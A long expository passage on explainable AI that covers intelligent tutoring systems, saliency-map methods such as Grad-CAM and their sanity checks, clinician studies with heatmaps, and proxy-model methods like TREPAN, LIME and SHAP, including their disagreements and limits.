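- Treat students' beliefs as views to understand, not as bugs to remove.
- Make the tutor a collaborator that can be wrong, not an authority that knows everything.

The advice about diagnosis fits the algebra results well, since a detailed diagnosis is wasted effort if reteaching is the tutor's only remedy or works as well as any other. The advice about authority would have helped GUIDON. A tutor designed to allow for its own mistakes could have asked the student why a patient's age suggested *Neisseria*, and the answer might have shown that the student's reasoning was better than the tutor's.

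Asking students is less straightforward. Most people who took the rainfall questionnaire first said they knew nothing about rainfall, but further questions showed that they often knew a good deal. A student who is confident in a misconception would not report it as one either. Students can tell a tutor what they are trying to do, or why they gave an answer, more reliably than how much they know.

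Some later designers let students see the model and help to correct it. Kay, in *Learner Control*, describes tutors that display a "skillometer", a set of bars showing the program's estimate of how far the student has mastered each skill. She argues that students should also be able to examine how the program reached these estimates, partly because they have a right to control personal information and partly because they can spot mistakes. The student model then needs explaining too. In Kay's example, a student who finds an entry for "minuend", the number from which another is subtracted, cannot correct it without knowing what the word means.

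### Why the method stayed in teaching

Tutors took a long time to build. Sokolnicki cites estimates of between 5 and 500 hours of development for each hour of computer-based teaching, with simple drills at the low end and simulations at the high end. The time depended partly on whether designers already knew why students made mistakes, which is what a bug library has to record. He describes the builders of intelligent tutors as craftsmen producing unique systems.

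Some of the work could be reused. Clancey connected GUIDON to the rules of SACON, an expert system for structural engineering, in about an hour, and GUIDON could then give a plausible lesson on the shape of a floor section. But SACON's rules already existed, and listing engineering students' typical mistakes would have been a further project. To teach a new subject that had no expert system, a designer would have had to build one first.

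The subjects also had to be narrow. GUIDON's lessons stayed within a library of physician-approved cases in which MYCIN's consultation had already determined every relevant fact. The tutor could therefore treat a difference between the student and MYCIN as something the student needed to learn. When a physician uses an expert system on a real patient and the two disagree, the physician may be right. A program that recorded the disagreement as a gap in the physician's knowledge would repeat GUIDON's mistake in patient care.

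People at work do not produce the kind of evidence a tutor depends on. A student answers many questions on the same skill and expects the tutor to judge the answers. A loan officer may only accept or reject a recommendation, which reveals little about their reasons, and is unlikely to want to be tested.

Finally, most tutors taught a subject, while someone using an AI system may need to understand the system itself. A student can learn the causes of rain from WHY without knowing how WHY chooses its questions. GUIDON was a partial exception because it taught how MYCIN solved problems. A student who did well would have been able to predict much of what MYCIN would ask and conclude, which is close to the mental model that Mueller and colleagues want explanations to produce. But this took a series of lessons, which would fit more easily into a medical student's training than into a physician's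 consultation.

In 2025–26, developers can quickly build conversational tutors on large language models, and many of these tutors rely on the model's default behaviour and a carefully written prompt to adapt to the student. Developers still use knowledge tracing, including newer neural-network versions, mainly to estimate which skills a student has mastered and choose what to practise next.

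## Saliency maps and other pictures of neural networks

Unlike MYCIN, a neural network that classifies photographs has no written rules to translate into English, so in the 2010s researchers began to explain such networks with pictures. The most common kind is the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affected the network's output. Methods measure this effect differently, and their maps of the same decision can look quite different.

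Researchers designed most of these methods for convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern appears. Later layers apply more filters to these grids to detect increasingly complex patterns, from edges and corners to things like dogs' faces. The last layer gives a score to each possible class, such as "Pomeranian" or "tennis ball".

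### Covering up the dog

The simplest method is to hide part of an image and see whether the network's answer changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it to test whether a network trained on 1.3 million photographs recognised objects or relied on their surroundings. They moved a grey square across a photograph, ran the network again at each position and recorded the probability it gave to the correct class. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network's top answer was "Pomeranian" at most positions of the square, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible.

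This method, called occlusion, is easy to trust because the map records real changes in the network's output, but it can mislead. If a photograph contains two dogs, hiding either one may make little difference, so neither will seem important. A grey square is also unlike anything in ordinary photographs, so the network may be reacting partly to the square. The method is slow too, since a 30 by 30 grid of positions requires running the network 900 times.

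### One number for each pixel

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, found a much faster way. They started from a linear model, in which the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much it matters. A deep network is far from linear, but for tiny changes to one particular image it behaves almost as if it were:

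S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b

Here, I is the image as a list of pixel values, S(I) is the score for the class and b is a constant. The list w is the gradient, with one number for each pixel that shows how fast the score changes as that pixel changes. Backpropagation, the procedure engineers use to train networks, can compute the whole list in a single pass.

If raising one pixel by 0.01 raises the "dog" score by 0.05, and raising another by the same amount lowers it by 0.08, their gradients are 5 and −8. The map shows only the size of each gradient, not its sign, so the second pixel appears brighter than the first, even though brightening it in the image would lower the score. In a colour image, each pixel has three gradients, one for each colour channel, and the map uses the largest of the three sizes.

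A gradient shows how a tiny change to an image would affect the network's score, which is different from showing what the answer depends on. Once a network has plenty of evidence for a dog, its score may hardly respond to small changes in the dog's face, although hiding the whole face would change the answer. Researchers call this saturation. One remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. Gradient maps also tend to be speckled, so another method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps from many slightly noisy copies of the image.

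*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as the gradient passes back through the network. The resulting maps look much cleaner, with crisp outlines of eyes, ears and fur. But they look nearly the same for every class, so in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" highlights both animals.

### Grad-CAM on a two-by-two grid

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted maps that would separate the cat from the dog. Their method works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex enough to represent parts of objects but the grid still records where they are. It first calculates a weight for each feature map:

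αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

In this formula, y is the score for the chosen class, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at row i and column j, and Z is the number of positions in the grid. The weight is therefore the average gradient over the whole feature map. The method then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces every negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

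Take a network with only two feature maps, each two by two. The first is [[1, 0], [0, 2]], with the top row written first, and the second is [[0, 3], [1, 0]]. If the gradients of the "dog" score across the first map are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, its weight is their average, 0.5. If those across the second are −0.5, −0.1, 0 and −0.2, its weight is −0.2. The calculation is then:

- First map: 0.5 × [[1, 0], [0, 2]] = [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]]
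- Second map: −0.2 × [[0, 3], [1, 0]] = [[0, −0.6], [−0.2, 0]]
- Sum: [[0.5, −0.6], [−0.2, 1]]
- After ReLU: [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]]

The bottom right corner counts most towards "dog" and the top left counts half as much. Real grids are larger, 14 by 14 in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used. The program stretches the result over the photograph as a blurry coloured patch.

ReLU keeps the map on the chosen object, but it also removes the evidence against the answer. In the example, the finished map shows nothing in the top right corner, although that corner counted against "dog" more strongly than the top left counted for it. Selvaraju and colleagues offered a second map to show this evidence, made by reversing the sign of the weights. Here it would give [[0, 0.6], [0.2, 0]], marking the regions whose removal would make the network more confident that it sees a dog.

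Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation to get a sharper picture, was tested on crowd workers. In one test, 43 workers saw a map for one of the two objects in a photograph and had to say which object it was. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 44% for guided backpropagation alone. In another, 54 workers compared maps from two networks that had given the same correct answer and rated which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favoured the more accurate network, the average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

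The most persuasive example, which involved no crowd workers, comes from Selvaraju and colleagues. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and its accuracy fell to 82% on new pictures. Grad-CAM showed that the network was relying on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%. Grad-CAM succeeded here, but the people reading its maps were developers who knew how to check the training data for the cause and could retrain the network.

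### What excites a unit

Feature visualisation shows what a part of the network responds to in general, so it is closer to a global explanation than to a local one. Simonyan and colleagues adapted a 2009 method by Erhan and others. They started from a blank image, kept the network's weights fixed and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the score for one class, with a penalty for extreme pixel values. The resulting images combine several aspects of an object. Zeiler and Fergus found the nine real images that activated a feature map most strongly and traced the response back to the pixels. In one case, the nine images seemed to have little in common, but the tracing showed that the feature map was responding to grass in the background. They also used such pictures to find faults in the first two layers of an earlier network, and their corrected design classified images more accurately.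 But a picture of what activates a unit does not show how much the unit affects a decision. For a photograph of a car, the strongest feature was the lettering on it, yet hiding a wheel affected the network's answer most. Researchers have since looked for meaningful units, and the circuits connecting them, in language models.

### Scrambling the weights

For several years, researchers mostly judged these pictures by eye. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls this a major limitation, because the judges were typically the people who had invented the method. Some papers also scored maps by how well they located the object in the photograph, which is misleading when the network relies on something else. If a network recognises wolves by the snow behind them, an accurate map should highlight the snow, and it would score poorly.

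*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to test saliency maps without knowing what the right map looks like. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. The researchers replaced the weights in stages, from the layer nearest the output backwards, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained the network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

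Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using any network.

Randomising the network's top layers scrambled which pixels integrated gradients marked as counting for and against the answer, but the bird in the photograph was still recognisable in the map. The method multiplies gradients by the image itself, so the image stays visible regardless of what the network has learned. Users could therefore wrongly take a recognisable bird as a sign that the network has recognised one.

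These results cast doubt on the crowd workers' ratings, because the maps that helped them pick the better network came from the two methods that failed. The two networks also had different architectures, and architecture can affect a map even when the weights are random. The workers may have been responding to that difference rather than to what the networks had learned.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the test had been unfair to guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues had used images with a single object, usually in the centre. A map for a trained network should highlight that object, but a map for a random network might highlight it too, because there is little else to highlight. The similarity between the two maps would then result from the choice of images.

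Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which each image contained more than one thing. In one, they paired photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random network. Guided backpropagation gave similarly good results on handwritten digits with added shapes, and so did plain gradients.

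This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. But for ordinary photographs of a single object, the user would still see much the same map from a trained network and a useless one. Yona and Greenfeld concluded instead that the test is too weak a basis for choosing between methods, because both methods passed once the task was suitable.

Another follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), supports the original division. It found that every tested method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights. Developers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents an image classifier with built-in saliency maps, reports that these maps change greatly when the weights are random.

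Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the network, not that the map is right. Selvaraju and colleagues had compared Grad-CAM with occlusion maps on 2,510 images and found an average rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 is perfect agreement. This was better than earlier methods but still weak. Guided Grad-CAM did slightly better, at 0.261, but later failed the randomisation test. The two checks measure different things, and neither is enough to establish that a map is faithful to the network.

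### What the network made of it

Even a perfectly faithful map leaves out much of what a user wants to know. A map that highlights a dog's ears doesn't show whether the network responded to their pointed shape, their width or the texture of the fur. A map also can't easily show the absence of something the network needed or a property of the whole image, such as poor contrast.

A saliency map also does not explain why the network rejected another answer, as MYCIN could when it had ruled out *Streptococcus*. The closest a user can get is a map for the rejected class, which may not show that the class was rejected. In the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so slightly that a person would not notice, but the network then gave "airliner" a probability close to 1 and "dog" a probability of about 1 in 10²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "dog" still correctly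 highlighted the dog. They presented this as evidence that the method is robust, but a user could not tell from the map that the network had ruled out a dog.

### Predicting the network's next answer

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested whether saliency maps improved people's mental models of a classifier. Their online study had 64 participants with technical backgrounds. For each of 14 photographs, participants studied 12 similar examples with the network's answers, then predicted whether it would report a cat or a horse in the new photograph. Half of the participants saw saliency maps beside the examples, and half of each group also saw the network's numerical scores. Participants earned 50 pence for each correct prediction.

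Participants correctly predicted 60.7% of the network's answers with maps and 55.1% without them, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Showing participants the scores made no significant difference. Both figures are below the 71% that someone would have scored by always answering "yes", since the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs.

Across all groups, participants scored 79.4% when the network was right but did worse than chance when it was wrong, with 46.9% for false alarms and 36.7% for animals it missed. (The paper's conclusion gives somewhat higher figures for these mistakes, also below half.) They expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only 42.9% of these deliberately difficult images. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to compare types of error, but an explanation ought to correct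 this kind of overconfidence.

The maps did affect what people noticed. Of the features that participants with maps named as important, 83.9% were ones a map could highlight, such as legs, ears and outlines. The figure for participants without maps was 54.6%, and they more often mentioned background and colour. Drawing attention to legs helps only if the legs matter, and when the network fails to recognise a horse, the map usually highlights almost nothing.

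In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested when maps help. They recruited 1,150 crowd workers and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. Each worker saw one type of map, no map, or a control map that marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the network. In each of three rounds, workers studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. The table shows the average share of correct predictions for four of the eight groups.

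| Task | No map | Control map | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 59% | 66% | 82% |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% | 83% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 56% | 60% | 54% |

In the first task, the researchers had trained the network on biased pictures so that it relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM's broad patches made this obvious. In the second, non-experts had to work out how a network distinguished leaves that they could not tell apart by shape. Plain gradients helped most, perhaps because they can pick out fine veins and edges. The gain from Grad-CAM was smaller and not statistically significant. In the third, where the network made many mistakes, none of the six methods helped.

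Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the failure with foxes. A standard measure of faithfulness did not predict which maps were useful, and if anything the more faithful ones helped slightly less. The complexity of the maps did not explain the failure either. The similarity of the highlighted regions in the two classes did fit the results. Snow and grass are easy to tell apart once someone knows to look at the background, but if the network relies on a fox's ears, the user still has to work out which property of the ears separates the two species. This explanation is tentative because there were only three tasks, but it fits well with the fact that saliency maps show where the evidence is in an image and not what it is.

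The husky result is also somewhat limited evidence for maps in general, because users rarely get such a clear case. The bias was strong and concerned a large, easily named part of the picture, and the model had only two answers to choose from.

### Bones in a chest X-ray

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians another example that should have been clear. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part; 226 were randomly assigned to see explanations and 231 to see none. Each judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, deciding whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the cases came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers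 had deliberately biased. The explanations were heatmaps laid over the patient's chest X-ray.

One biased model predicted pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted the collar bones, ribs and spine, where low bone density indicates age, and largely ignored the lungs. A clinician should be able to see that the collar bones are a poor basis for diagnosing pneumonia.

On their own, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. Healthcare Dive reports that adding heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points, which was not statistically significant.

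The study is strong evidence against relying on clinicians to use heatmaps to catch a biased model. It was large and randomised, its participants were professionals, and the maps highlighted the wrong part of the body. The cases were survey vignettes, so participants may have taken less care than with a real patient, but they were probably also under less time pressure than a doctor on a ward.

Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, thought that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A highlighted collar bone shows which part of the image the model relied on. To recognise the bias, the clinician must also work out that the model was estimating the patient's age. The clinician must then decide to distrust its answer.

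### Heatmaps in hospitals since then

Clinicians still see these maps in research and in some trials on real patients. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, 23 of them published in 2025. Grad-CAM was the most common method, appearing in 20 studies. Most studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians.

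Clinicians generally like the maps. In a survey, 97 clinicians from several specialties rated Grad-CAM explanations as easy to understand and trustworthy. But when researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of explanation, the doctors often understood less than they thought they did.

Studies that measured decisions were less encouraging. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second gain was not significant. Of the decisions that the explanations led them to change, 31% changed for the worse. Every surgeon saw the conditions in the same order, so some of the map's small gain might have come from looking at the scans again.

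Researchers also gave 45 emergency physicians AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps while the physicians were treating patients with suspected COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another trial, which used Grad-CAM at three hospitals, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis. The maps may therefore sometimes help in practice, although some or all of the gain may have come from the AI's predictions.

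Another experiment tested whether 92 radiologists relied on AI appropriately across 2,760 decisions. Heatmaps did not stop them from following incorrect suggestions, even when the researchers added numerical details. The researchers had drawn the heatmaps by hand, so an unfaithful method cannot explain the result. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to the maps when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

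The first gradient maps appeared more than a decade ago. *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), written for the French data protection authority, concludes that no technique for explaining deep learning has yet achieved consensus.

One alternative is to have a second network alter an X-ray just enough to reverse the first network's answer, so the user can compare the two versions and see what made the difference. In the most rigorous study that Ud Din and colleagues found, researchers randomly assigned 118 people to see these altered images, the kind of saliency map Alqaraawi and colleagues had used, or explanations from LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction. The altered images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. They partly show what mattered in a region of the image, which a heatmap doesn't, but the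 participants were not medical experts, so the study can't show whether the images would help a doctor notice a biased model.

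## Proxy models: LIME, SHAP and their forerunners

A loan application consists of named values such as income and debt, so a list of reasons can explain the decision instead of a picture. One way to get such a list from a neural network is to fit a proxy model, a simple model that imitates the network, and show people how the proxy works. The idea is older than deep learning, and one early program, TREPAN, dates from 1996, when neural networks were small but already hard to interpret.

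### A tree grown by questioning a network

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik used the TREPAN algorithm to turn a trained network into a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to an answer. Ordinary decision-tree algorithms work from a fixed set of examples. Each question divides the examples between branches, so few are left for choosing the last questions. TREPAN avoids this shortage by making up new examples and running the network on them. To choose a question for heart patients over 60 with chest pain, for example, it would invent more such patients until it had at least 1,000, then look for the question that best separated the network's answers.

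TREPAN extends the tree at the branch where this could most increase agreement with the network. It chooses the branch by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that 30% of cases reach, with disagreement on 20% of them, scores 0.06. A branch that 10% reach, with disagreement on half, scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends the first branch before the second. In the tests, it stopped when the tree reached 15 questions.

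On records of 303 heart patients, the network was right 84.5% of the time, TREPAN's tree 81.8% and an ordinary tree 71.0%. TREPAN's tree gave the same answer as the network for 94.1% of test patients, and across four tasks the figure ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. For about one heart patient in 17, therefore, the tree explains an answer the network did not give. Even when the answers match, the tree may have reached them in a different way.

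Craven and Shavlik wanted end users as well as designers to understand the network. They acknowledged that comprehensibility is hard to measure, so they counted the questions and conditions in each tree instead. A short tree is probably easier to read than a long one, but they did not test this with people.

### LIME and the snow behind the wolves

A small tree can't imitate a very complex model everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, therefore proposed imitating it only in the neighbourhood of one case. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), produces a local explanation and needs nothing from the model except its answers. To explain how a program classified a message, LIME works as follows:

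1. It treats the message as a list of words, each of which can be present or absent.
2. It makes thousands of copies with random words removed.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the probability the model gives.
4. It weights each copy by how close it is to the original message.
5. It fits a weighted sum of a few words that reproduces the recorded probabilities as well as possible, especially for the closest copies.

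The weights in that sum are the explanation. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches instead of removing words. In mathematical form, it looks for

ξ(x) = argmin [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)], over all g in G

Here, x is the case, f is the original model and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in the paper's experiments simply ruled out sums with more than a set number of words. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

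L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

In this sum, z is an altered copy and z′ is its list of present and absent words. The closeness weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that classified newsgroup messages as Christian or atheist with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheist group. On web pages about religion, the program's accuracy was only 57.3%.

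Crowd workers with no background in machine learning generally picked the better of two such programs using LIME's explanations. Others improved the worse program by crossing out irrelevant words, which took about 11 minutes over three rounds. This is good evidence that lay people can interpret a short list of words, though choosing and repairing a classifier is normally a developer's job.

For the paper's best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to label any animal in snow a wolf. Participants first saw its answers for ten photographs, without explanations. It got two wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Participants then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches that counted towards the answer.

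| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues chose graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, because the task required some familiarity with misleading correlations. The result therefore shows that LIME can help people who already know what kind of fault to look for. The experiment had no comparison group, so a second look at the photographs may account for some of the change, though probably not most of it.

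LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the pieces of the input it removes. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so no set of patches can explain the label.

### Dividing the credit for a loan

LIME's closeness weights are a rule of thumb, and different weights give different explanations. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used game theory to choose the weights in a principled way. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's winnings fairly among players who contributed different amounts. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) treats the features of a case as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

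Suppose a model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. Knowing nothing about her, it would predict the baseline, 0.30. With her income alone it would predict 0.50, with her debt record alone 0.40, and with both 0.80. Income adds 0.20 if it comes first but 0.40 if it comes after the debt record, because the two reinforce each other. The Shapley value is the average over every possible order:

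| Order | Income adds | Debt record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Debt record first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two contributions add up to 0.50, exactly the distance from the baseline to the prediction. For n features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

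The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's prediction given only those features. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this fraction is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that add up contributions in this way, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions and the baseline must add up to the prediction. A missing feature must contribute nothing. And if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, its contribution must not fall.

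LIME does not generally meet these conditions. In the loan example, if the full application has a weight of 1, each version with one item missing has a weight of 0.5, and the version with both missing has a weight of 0.25, the best-fitting sum credits income with 0.33 and the debt record with 0.23. Its total for the full application is 0.78 instead of 0.80. Other weights would change the credits again.

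The exact calculation needs a prediction for every combination of features, or more than a million for 20 features. A version called Kernel SHAP therefore estimates the contributions from a sample of these combinations, using a regression like LIME's but with weights chosen to produce Shapley values.

To test whether SHAP matched human intuition, Lundberg and Lee gave crowd workers simple rules and asked them to divide the credit. One test asked 30 people about a sickness score that was 5 with fever or cough alone but 2 with both. The other asked 52 people to divide $5 in winnings among three men, where the amount won depended on the highest score any of them achieved. The answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or a third method. This supports Shapley's idea of fairness, but the participants already knew the rule, unlike a user who needs an explanation.

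### What to put in place of a missing income

A model normally needs a value for every feature, so it can't run on the loan application with the debt record removed. Whoever calculates the contributions has to decide what "absent" means, and the results depend on that decision.

The simplest choice is to replace an absent feature with a fixed reference value. For example, suppose a model adds 0.01 to its prediction for every £1,000 of income. If the reference is zero, an income of £30,000 contributes +0.30, which counts in the applicant's favour. If the reference is an average income of £40,000, the same income contributes −0.10, which counts against her.

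Another choice is to borrow the missing values from other applicants, but it matters which ones. Suppose a model uses only income. It predicts 0.80 for high earners and 0.40 for everyone else, and half of all applicants are high earners, so the average prediction is 0.60. In one district, 90% of applicants are high earners. The bank wants to explain its prediction for a high earner who lives there:

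- **Borrowing from all applicants.** Knowing only her district leaves the expected prediction at 0.60. The district contributes nothing and income contributes 0.20.
- **Borrowing from applicants in the same district.** Knowing only her district raises the expected prediction to 0.76. Averaged over both orders, the district contributes 0.08 and income 0.12.

Both calculations can be right, depending on the question. An applicant who asks what the model used should get the result based on all applicants, because the model doesn't use the district. A regulator worried about indirect discrimination may prefer the other result, which shows that the district predicts the outcome. Drawing values from all applicants can also produce unrealistic people, such as a retired 20-year-old, and the model's predictions for them may mean little. TREPAN has the same weakness, because it draws each value for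 its invented patients separately.

Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP values fills in left-out features with values from similar cases. To make the calculation practical, they suggested assuming that features are independent, which means taking those values from all cases instead. In the example, the definition gives the district 0.08 and the approximation gives it zero. Readers cannot tell from the label "SHAP value" alone which of the two a chart displays.

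The choice also affects how people respond. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight meanings of "absent" in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. Reviewers found explanations that used zero as the reference value more confusing than average. They found explanations clearer than average when every missing feature was drawn separately from the data. Three other versions, including one that took values from similar cases, made reviewers more confident than having no explanation did. Common technical scores for explanations, such as how few features they rely on, did not predict which ones people would find clear.

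### When the methods disagree

Developers often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, 21 of whom said they had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

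The researchers then measured how often this happens, comparing LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods used for saliency maps. One measure was the share of top features that two explanations have in common. If one ranks income, debt and age highest, in that order, and the other ranks debt, income and job, they share two of the three features but place neither in the same position.

One network was trained on the records of criminal defendants, with only seven features. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods agreed less on news articles, where every word is a feature. LIME and SHAP agreed much more on photographs divided into patches, with an average correlation of 0.90. The researchers used enough samples for the results to settle, so random noise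 is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement.

Some of the disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, whereas SHAP compares the case with a baseline that may be far away. But this only helps people who know what each method measures. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers, the reasons participants gave for choosing one included the method's theory or how recently it was published (33%) and a better match with their intuition (32%). Choosing by intuition is risky because an explanation is most useful when it reveals unexpected behaviour in the model.

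The paper also reports that 86% of responses described either a personal rule of thumb for settling disagreements at work or no way to settle them. That figure comes from 14 people, so it is only a rough guide to the profession.

One response, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This would spare users some confusion, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

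Even a single method can give unstable answers when features are correlated. Suppose a bank records both salary and total income. Two equally accurate models might rely on different ones, so a ranking of feature importance that is faithful to each model has to change between them. A ranking that stays the same must misdescribe one of the models or leave the two features unordered. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated in this way. The changed ranking reflects a real difference between the models, but it becomes a problem when a bank retrains its model and a customer whose circumstances have not changed gets a new reason for the same refusal.

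Developers can also deliberately make LIME and SHAP explanations hide a model's bias, as earlier research cited by Krishna and colleagues has shown.

### Would a higher income help?

An applicant who reads that her income contributed +0.10 will probably conclude that earning more would help her further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this inference is unreliable.

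In the simplest case, where the model uses only income, the SHAP contribution of income is the prediction for this applicant minus the average prediction, say 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. This subtraction doesn't measure whether the prediction rises or falls just above her present income, so two models that differ in this way can both give +0.10.

The theorem extends this to any method whose contributions add up to the difference from the baseline and which, when a model simply adds up separate effects, credits each feature with its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. Let p be the guaranteed chance of recognising a model that rises with income, judging by the contribution alone, and q the guaranteed chance of recognising one that falls. If the model can be sufficiently complex, as neural networks can, then

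p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves one half for each, so using the contribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof leaves the model unchanged near the applicant and alters it for incomes far from the applicant's, which can produce any contribution.

This is a worst-case result and might not hold for real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard data sets. They tested whether each method could show if increasing a feature would raise the prediction, and if the prediction was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as chance.

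In SHAP's defence, it was never meant to answer these questions. It divides up the difference between a prediction and a baseline, and does so correctly. But people also use it to predict the effect of changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival.

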